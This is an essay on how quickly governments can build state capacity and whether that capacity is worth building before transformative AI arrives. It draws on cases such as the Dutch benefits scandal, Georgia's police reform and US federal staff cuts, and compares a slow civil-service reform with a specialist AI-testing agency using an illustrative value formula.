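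The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores but couldn't see why the model had chosen them. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small contribution could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

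More accurate AI would have prevented only some of this harm. It might have detected a student's uneven earnings, but it wouldn't have made Australian officials listen to their lawyers or changed the Dutch repayment rule. A weaker state might have done less damage, since it couldn't have matched the records or collected the debts. But journalists, lawyers and parliamentary or judicial inquiries eventually exposed both schemes, and both governments paid compensation. A country without independent institutions might never have ended such a scheme.

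Many governments could still make similar mistakes. In the OECD's survey, only 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before officials used an AI system, and only 11 audited systems afterwards.

### Looking like a capable state

Ordinary reform is usually slow too, partly because a government can appear to reform without changing much. Pritchett and colleagues argue that an organisation can win support either by doing its job or by resembling organisations that do the job well elsewhere. Passing a model law is much easier than enforcing it, and foreign donors often reward governments for passing it. Rethink Priorities builds on this research when it warns about governments that copy the form of good institutions.

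In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse and jail after a period of violence. Magistrates rarely visited, and the courthouse opened for cases only twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases built up. Mozambique introduced budget laws and software that donors rated above those of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. The country averaged a B for its rules but a C for putting them into practice. Its officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

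Donors can make matters worse by expecting a new organisation to do too much too soon, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". If the organisation fails, people lose confidence in the reform, and staff go back to whatever worked before. A new AI regulator with five employees could fail in the same way if its government expected it to inspect every hospital and bank.

To estimate how long weak states would take to catch up, Pritchett and colleagues put government effectiveness on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore). They assumed that every country had started at 1 when it became independent and would continue at its average pace:

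years needed = years since independence × (10 − score) / (score − 1)

Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years, so it would need 60 × 7.5 / 1.5 = 300 years to reach Singapore's level. On an average of this measure and two others, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years and the next 15 would need 209.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures describe the past better than the future. When a country's score is close to 1, the formula divides by a very small number, so small disagreements between measures produce enormous differences in the estimates. Haiti's, for example, range from 583 to 4,080 years. The formula also assumes a constant pace, and in 1960 it would have given a very misleading forecast for South Korea.

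Andrews and colleagues later found that capability had declined in 70 of 102 developing countries since 1996. Some of this may be an artefact, because one of the two measures of change compares countries with one another each year, so a country that improves at the average rate appears to stand still. But even countries that improved faster than 90% of the others gained only about 0.03 points a year on a ten-point scale. At that rate, a country would need 78 years to go from the top of the "weak" group to the bottom of the "strong" group, a threshold only slightly above Uruguay's level.

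### Faster reforms in Georgia and Britain

A single agency can improve much faster than a whole state. In Georgia, protests forced out the president in November 2003, and the next year the new government dismissed the entire traffic police, about 15,000 officers notorious for demanding bribes. It recruited a much smaller patrol force through open competition, gave it new cars and uniforms, and raised pay roughly tenfold. By 2010 only about 1% of Georgians reported paying a bribe to the traffic police.

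Traffic policing was well suited to fast reform. Recruits could learn the basic work within months, and drivers knew immediately whether an officer had asked for money. The new president had won 96% of the vote, so the dismissed officers had few powerful allies left.

Within about two years Georgia had a much more capable police force, but it did not reform its courts to the same extent, and people still had little protection if the government misused the police. The number of prisoners roughly quadrupled by 2011, judges acquitted hardly anyone, and in 2007 the police violently broke up opposition protests. Videos of guards abusing prisoners helped the government lose the 2012 election.

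Britain acquired expertise in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, even faster. In June 2023 its technology department had only one full-time specialist in the field. The government had recently promised £100 million for a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). By May 2024 the institute employed more than 30 technical staff, had tested several leading models and had published its testing software for others to use.

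The institute could grow quickly because it had the prime minister's support and could pay more than the civil service usually does. Britain also had many suitable candidates, partly because Google DeepMind and several strong universities are there. A government in Peru or Kenya could copy the institute's structure within weeks but would find it much harder to recruit equally skilled staff. The British institute started without legal power to make companies hand over their models or to stop a release.

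### What two years would be enough for

The quickest successes involved one agency with a clear task, leaders who wanted it to work and results that somebody could check. Within two years, a government with those advantages could probably assemble a team to test AI models, issue much better flood warnings, replace a corrupt inspectorate or, if its records were already electronic, use AI to search public contracts for fraud. A payment or identity system for a large country takes longer, and judging by Aadhaar and the smartcards, about five years would be fast.

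Schools and courts take longer still to improve, because they depend on thousands of people using their judgement where few others can see them. AI could make more of this work visible, as the fingerprint checks did for wages. For example, it could compare a judge's rulings in similar cases and flag those that favour one landowner. But someone would still have to investigate the judge, and officials may be unwilling to do so if the landowner has friends in the ministry.

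AI could also help people directly when officials fail them. A farmer can get advice from a phone if the government's agricultural adviser never visits. This works less well for decisions that other people have to accept. If an AI system ruled on a land dispute between the farmer and a richer neighbour, the loser would want to appeal, and the police would need a reason to enforce a ruling against the neighbour.

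People come to trust courts only after they have repeatedly seen powerful litigants lose and obey the ruling. Automated surveillance might produce obedience much sooner, but people who obey out of fear have little reason to report a corrupt official or believe a public warning.

A weak state could therefore catch up in some areas long before others. It might produce excellent forecasts and pay wages reliably but still have the same courts. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, most countries will have to rely on roughly the courts and legislatures they have now to control how their governments use it.

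## What capacity built now is worth if present conditions persist and if they are reset

If a government starts reforming its courts today, transformative AI may arrive before it finishes, or courts may no longer decide much afterwards. The reform could still be worthwhile, depending on how soon transformative AI arrives, how much the reform would help during the transition, and how likely courts are to matter later. No past event closely resembles the arrival of transformative AI, but state capacity has sometimes survived revolutions, defeat in war and the end of communism.

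### Capacity after the end of communism

When communist rule ended in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, more than twenty countries changed their economic systems within a few years. Output fell in all of them, but by very different amounts. It fell by 18% between 1990 and 1995 in Uzbekistan, which reformed slowly, and by 36% to 60% in the early 1990s in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which freed prices and trade much faster.

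Economists argued for much of the 1990s about whether quick or gradual reform was better. Popov (2000), in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism*, concluded that both sides had overlooked a more important factor, the strength of a country's institutions. Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, tested this again on 28 economies, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia. Popov defines strong institutions as a state's ability to enforce its own rules, whatever they are, which is close to state capacity.

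One sign that a state had lost this ability was a fall in its revenue as a share of GDP. Popov estimated that each percentage point of that fall went with about 1.1% less output in 1996 relative to 1989, so a state whose revenue shrank by 20 points of GDP would have had about 20% less output than a similar state whose revenue held steady. The fall in revenue, together with war, inflation, starting income, the distortions left by central planning and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy, explained 91% of the differences between countries in how far output fell. The speed of reform made no clear difference to the fall in output, though further reform did seem to help growth once the recovery began.

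The fit is less impressive than it looks, because there are six explanatory variables and only 28 countries. Revenue may also have fallen because the economy shrank, since communist states had relied heavily on profits from state-owned factories. Some of the rule-of-law ratings date from after the collapse, when raters already knew which countries had done badly.

The contrasts between countries are more persuasive. China freed its prices gradually and Vietnam freed most of its prices at once, but both kept strong states and neither had a recession. Poland and its neighbours quickly replaced communist institutions with democratic ones that worked. Most former Soviet republics lost the old means of control before they had new ones, and could no longer collect taxes or enforce contracts reliably.

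Popov thinks that holding competitive elections before the rule of law is firmly established usually harms the economy, which challenges the case for building accountability first. But the central European countries became fully democratic and did comparatively well, though perhaps partly because they were close to western markets and hoped to join the European Union. Official output figures from Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, two of the apparent successes, are also hard to trust.

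A simple calculation in the same paper shows why a state might need capacity during an abrupt change. Suppose a fifth of the economy becomes uncompetitive, and the country invests 10% of its output each year in the rest. If the uncompetitive fifth closes at once, output takes seven years to recover. If it shrinks by 30% a year, output recovers by the fifth year, and if it shrinks by 10% a year, output never falls. A government facing sudden competition from AI might want to slow the change similarly, but it would need to choose which firms to support, pay them and eventually end the payments, and weak states often fail to end them.

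### Officials who outlasted their governments

Germany's professional civil service has survived several changes of regime. Derlien's *Developments in the German higher civil service* describes how Prussian rules that in effect gave officials a job for life outlasted the revolution of 1848. After the revolution of 1918, the new republic wrote the professional civil service into its constitution, and West Germany revived this tradition in 1949.

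Many of the officials stayed too. According to The Local's *Most of post-war justice ministry were Nazis* (2016), 90 of the 170 leading lawyers and judges who worked in West Germany's justice ministry between 1949 and 1973 had belonged to the Nazi party. In 1957 the share among senior officials was 77%. The new state got experienced lawyers, but keeping them did serious harm. The Irish Times' *‘Rosenburg File’ exposes Nazi influence in postwar Germany* reports that Heiko Maas, then justice minister, believed the number of former Nazis explained why the country failed for so long to prosecute Nazi crimes and again discriminated against gay people and Sinti and Roma.

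Japan's civil service survived defeat in 1945 with even less disruption. The American occupiers dismantled the armed forces and the big business groups, and abolished the Home Ministry, which had helped run the police state. But Dower, in *The Useful War*, calls the purge of the rest of the bureaucracy negligible. Country Studies, a reference series, attributes this partly to the fact that General MacArthur's staff governed indirectly and so depended on Japanese civil servants to carry out their orders.

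AI could weaken a new government's reason for keeping its predecessor's officials. If it could run the tax system with software and a few hundred loyal staff, it would have less need of the old tax inspectors. Germany and Japan may therefore make capacity look more durable than it would be in the AI transition. They are also examples of capacity surviving without accountability, since many of the same officials served a dictatorship and then a democracy.

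### How quickly a state can lose capacity

Capacity can also shrink without a change of regime. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes US federal staffing after President Trump ordered cuts. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025, and the agencies hired about 127,000. By January 2026 their workforce was more than 11% smaller than in December 2024. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1% and the Department of Education by over 45%.

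Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026) calculate in *‘Dumbsizing’* that about one in six federal employees left within 12 months. Most resigned or retired, many under a programme that paid them for several months after they stopped working. The programme did not distinguish between good and bad performers, and people who could easily find another job had the most reason to accept. At the government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), staff numbers fell by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026. GAO (2026) found that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service.

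A government that cuts staff saves money and loses little capacity if the work was unnecessary or AI can do it. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM disputed an analysis of how many departing employees agencies had replaced, and pointed out that, by the same analysis, agencies had not replaced about 85% of them. OPM has also proposed using AI tools in offices with fewer staff.

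But some of the vacant jobs seem necessary. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that between January and August the government usually hires nearly 300 food inspectors and about 1,000 people to decide veterans' disability claims. In the same months of 2026, it hired one food inspector and six people to decide claims. Total hiring was only about a quarter below normal, so the overall figures don't show these gaps.

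An earlier case suggests that part of the loss is temporary. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. Government Executive (2023) reports that both lost more than half their staff, and that one of them, the Economic Research Service, published half as many articles and reports in 2020 as in 2018. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found that staff numbers and output had largely recovered by September 2021, but that most employees at both agencies were new and had less experience than the people they replaced.

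Whether state capacity survives an upheaval seems to depend less on the size of the upheaval than on whether the people in power want that capacity and have a substitute for it. Japan's officials kept their jobs after the country lost a war, while American officials lost or quit theirs after an ordinary election.

### Slow and fast spending

Charities face a similar problem, and Tristan Cook has built a simple model of it. Cook divides projects into fast ones, such as supplying pain relief, which help immediately but only briefly, and slow ones, such as education or animal welfare laws, which produce benefits for years. If the arrival of AGI made later benefits irrelevant, a slow project would lose everything it would have achieved from then on, while a fast project would lose almost nothing.

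In the model, a funder's past spending on slow projects builds up a stock of benefits, S, which changes according to

dS/dt = g(x) − δS

where x is this year's spending on slow projects, g(x) is how much that spending adds, and δ is the rate at which old benefits wear off. Extra spending of either kind does less and less good, so the best plan usually includes both. In one example, the best fast project did five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. Cook first assumed a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, then moved this to 2030 and left everything else the same. The best plan then spent more on fast projects. The model also allows for a warning a year before AGI arrives, after which the funder would spend everything on fast projects.

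Cook offered this as an illustration, not a guide to decisions, and it only partly fits state capacity. A law that lets a government inspect AI companies is slow to pass but might be most useful during the transition itself, and Cook's model doesn't count that benefit for slow projects.

In the online discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Cook still thought money would probably be useless after AGI, because humans would most likely lose control or die out, and even good outcomes would probably look very unlike the present. Another participant had already argued that AI could make savings more valuable just when billions of people without work needed help. A third expected a period in which AI was changing society quickly but ordinary people could still influence the result, and suggested funding things that would help both now and during that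 period, such as faster clinical trials and better democratic procedures.

Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, makes a related argument to funders in other fields. Conrad funds alternatives to meat and thinks there is at least a 50% chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years. If so, scientists may find it much easier to grow meat in a laboratory, and government approval may become the main obstacle, so Conrad would spend more on changing the regulations. Conrad cites as a warning the funders of global health and climate work who gave too little thought to a second Trump presidency, which had roughly even odds, and were unprepared when the new administration dismantled America's foreign aid agency.

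Funders of state capacity could reason in the same way about a tax office, where legal powers and working courts may soon be scarcer than analysis. One reader found it odd to expect AI so soon and still work on anything else. Conrad agreed that people should consider switching, but thought most would do more good in a field they already knew. Conrad was only about 70% confident in the overall argument. Much of it would still hold if AI took longer, because regulators have to approve new foods either way.

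### A formula for the value of capacity

Capacity can pay off before the transition, during it and afterwards. A simple way to add these up is

value = bn + T + pbm

where b is the yearly benefit in ordinary times and n is the number of years the capacity is in use before the transition. T is the extra benefit during the transition, and it counts only if the capacity is ready in time. The letter p is the probability that present institutions still matter afterwards, and m is how many of the following 30 years the capacity is in use. Someone who accepts the persistence model would put p close to 1, and someone who accepts the reset model would put it close to 0.

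Suppose a government can choose between a slow reform, such as rebuilding its civil service, and a small specialist agency that tests AI systems. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| | Slow reform | Specialist agency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 60 |
| Years to build | 3 | 1 |
| Yearly benefit | 10 | 4 |
| Benefit in the transition, if ready | 60 | 40 |

Three years is optimistic for a civil service, given how long such reforms have taken. With p at 0.2 and no discount for benefits that come later, the results are:

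| Transformative AI arrives in | Reform: before + during + after | Reform: value per unit of cost | Agency: before + during + after | Agency: value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0 + 0 + 58 | 0.58 | 4 + 40 + 24 | 1.13 |
| Year 5 | 20 + 60 + 60 | 1.40 | 16 + 40 + 24 | 1.33 |
| Year 15 | 120 + 60 + 60 | 2.40 | 56 + 40 + 24 | 2.00 |

If AI arrives in year 2, the reform is finished a year too late for the transition. It then produces benefits for 29 years, but only if institutions still matter, so it is worth 0.2 × 10 × 29 = 58, which is less than it cost. If AI arrives in year 3, just as the reform is finished, both options are worth 1.20 per unit of cost. If AI arrives later than that, the reform is the better choice.

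Under a complete reset (p = 0), the agency stays ahead for longer, and the reform overtakes it only if AI takes more than nine years to arrive. If AI arrives in year 5, the reform is worth 0.80 per unit of cost and the agency 0.93. With p at 1, the reform is worth more than the agency at all three dates. Even if the reform is finished a year late, it is worth 2.90 per unit of cost, compared with 2.73 for the agency.

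The formula also gives the lowest p at which the reform pays for itself. If AI arrives in year 5, that is the value of p that satisfies

20 + 60 + 300p = 100

which is about 0.07. A government could be 93% sure that the transition will sweep its institutions away and still break even. But this result depends heavily on the benefit of 60 during the transition. Without it, the equation becomes 20 + 300p = 100, and p has to be about 0.27. The second figure may be more realistic for a small country that has no influence over the leading AI companies, though such a country could still get something from being able to support people who lose their jobs.

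Misuse can destroy most of the value. Suppose unchecked rulers use the reformed civil service against their own citizens, so that the transition brings a loss of 60 instead of a gain. With AI arriving in year 5, the total is 20 − 60 + 60 = 20, or 0.20 per unit of cost. Even this is generous, because the later benefit of 60 requires the same rulers to govern well for the next 30 years. If that benefit also became a loss, the total would be −100. A one-in-three chance of the milder case, or a one-in-six chance of the worse one, would reduce the reform's expected value to its cost.

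A government that fears AI will arrive early could still pursue the reform by dividing it into three parts of equal cost and benefit and finishing one each year. If AI arrived in year 2, two parts would be ready, and the reform would be worth about 1.03 per unit of cost instead of 0.58. This works only if each part is useful without the others, as an electronic register of court cases probably would be. A new commercial court would not be useful without trained judges.

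### How soon AI might arrive

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot, AI will become good enough at research that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

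Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Several simple extrapolations of recent trends put the first step between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their own more detailed model, restricted to versions that match the 1.7 estimate, gives February 2027. The methods don't independently confirm one another, because several rely on the same reports from Anthropic.

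Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

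The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's latest estimates, and at least one of its forecasts already looked too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. On the other hand, forecasts of very early dates change quickly and could also move back to later dates. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now believe has happened.

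The formula depends on when AI has large effects on society, which none of these dates quite measures. Those effects could come years after the AI itself, or before AI meets the panel's strict definition. The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, and another 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity.

Someone unsure which forecast to believe can average over them. Suppose AI will arrive in either year 2 or year 15, with p at 0.2 as before. The agency is the better choice if the chance of year 2 is above about 42%. At 50%, the agency is worth 1.57 per unit of cost and the reform 1.49. At 10%, the agency is worth 1.91 and the reform 2.22. So someone who puts the chance at 50% and someone who puts it at 10% would rank the options differently, but with these numbers both would think each option worth its cost.

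A very early arrival leaves almost no time to set up even the agency. If AI arrives exactly a year from now, an agency that the government starts today will be ready just in time and worth 1.07 per unit of cost. If the government starts six months later, the agency will miss the transition and be worth only 0.39. With so little time, giving more staff and powers to an existing agency would be safer than founding a new one.

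### Where the formula misleads

The biggest uncertainty is T. No evidence supports 60 over 6 or 6,000, and the formula can show how much the result depends on T but can't be used to estimate it. If good government during the transition could prevent a dictatorship that would otherwise last for centuries, T would outweigh everything else in the formula, which is roughly what Winter and Bullock believe. If a few companies and one or two governments will decide everything, T might be close to zero for most countries.

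The formula also treats p as fixed, but what governments build could change it. A treaty that guaranteed smaller countries a say over advanced AI would make their institutions more likely to matter afterwards. Capacity that helps a country negotiate such a treaty would be worth more than the formula implies.

AI might also make the same reform much cheaper later. Suppose a government could buy the whole reform for 30 soon after AI arrives. Already having it would then save the government only 30, however many years of benefit followed. With AI arriving in year 5 and p at 0.2, the benefit after the transition falls from 60 to 6, and the value of the reform drops from 1.40 per unit of cost to 0.86. This matters most for skills that AI can supply, such as analysing tax returns, and less for trust between agencies or a court's reputation for fairness, which a government probably couldn't buy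 quickly at any price.

Leaving out discounting also makes the slow reform look better than it should. If benefits lose 3% of their value for each year of delay, then when AI arrives in year 5 the reform is worth 1.03 per unit of cost and the agency 1.04, so the reform's small advantage disappears. The events in Washington are another reason to give distant benefits less weight. If there were a 5% chance each year that a government would dismantle the reform, 30 years of benefit would shrink to an expected 15 years' worth, approximately.

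Finally, the agency and the courts can complement each other, though the comparison makes them look like rivals. An agency that finds a dangerous fault in an AI system needs a court that will uphold its order to withdraw the product. Besley and Persson's finding that legal and fiscal capacity raise each other's returns suggests that an agency and good courts could be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A country with good courts might do best to build the agency first, while a country with bad courts might get little from an agency until its courts improve.

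### Capacity that is useful under both models

The safest investments are useful every year, take little time to build and would be hard to misuse. Electronic procurement records, for example, help auditors find corrupt contracts now, and in the transition they would show which AI systems the government was buying and from whom. The records will remain useful for decades if institutions persist, and the government will still have caught some fraud if they don't. Security staff who can investigate an attack on a public database are a similar investment, because criminals already attack these databases.

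Legal powers are also worth having in both cases, even though some would seldom be used in ordinary times. A duty on AI companies to report serious incidents costs the government little. Lawmakers could impose it within about a year if they wanted to, and AI can't supply the legal authority for it. The same is true of an agreement on who may order a model's withdrawal and for how long. For a poorer country, a way to pay people who have no formal job may be a better use of scarce money, because it would help after floods and droughts as well as after sudden job losses.

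Slow reforms of courts and the civil service are worth most if institutions persist or transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. A single forecast isn't enough reason to neglect them, but governments that expect AI soon have reason to begin with the parts they can finish soonest. Training thousands of people for routine analysis seems much less worthwhile, because AI may soon do that work. A surveillance system is quick to build and could be very effective in the transition, but its value under the formula is high only if its users stay accountable.

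Capacity also has to survive until someone needs it. A government could protect an agency by writing its budget and duties into law, and by making it hard to dismiss its experts without good reason. American officials had some protection like this, and hundreds of thousands left anyway. Stronger protection would make it harder for a future government to destroy the agency, but also to remove staff who were incompetent or disloyal to the law. West Germany's justice ministry kept its experienced lawyers, and for years some of them helped shield Nazi criminals from prosecution.
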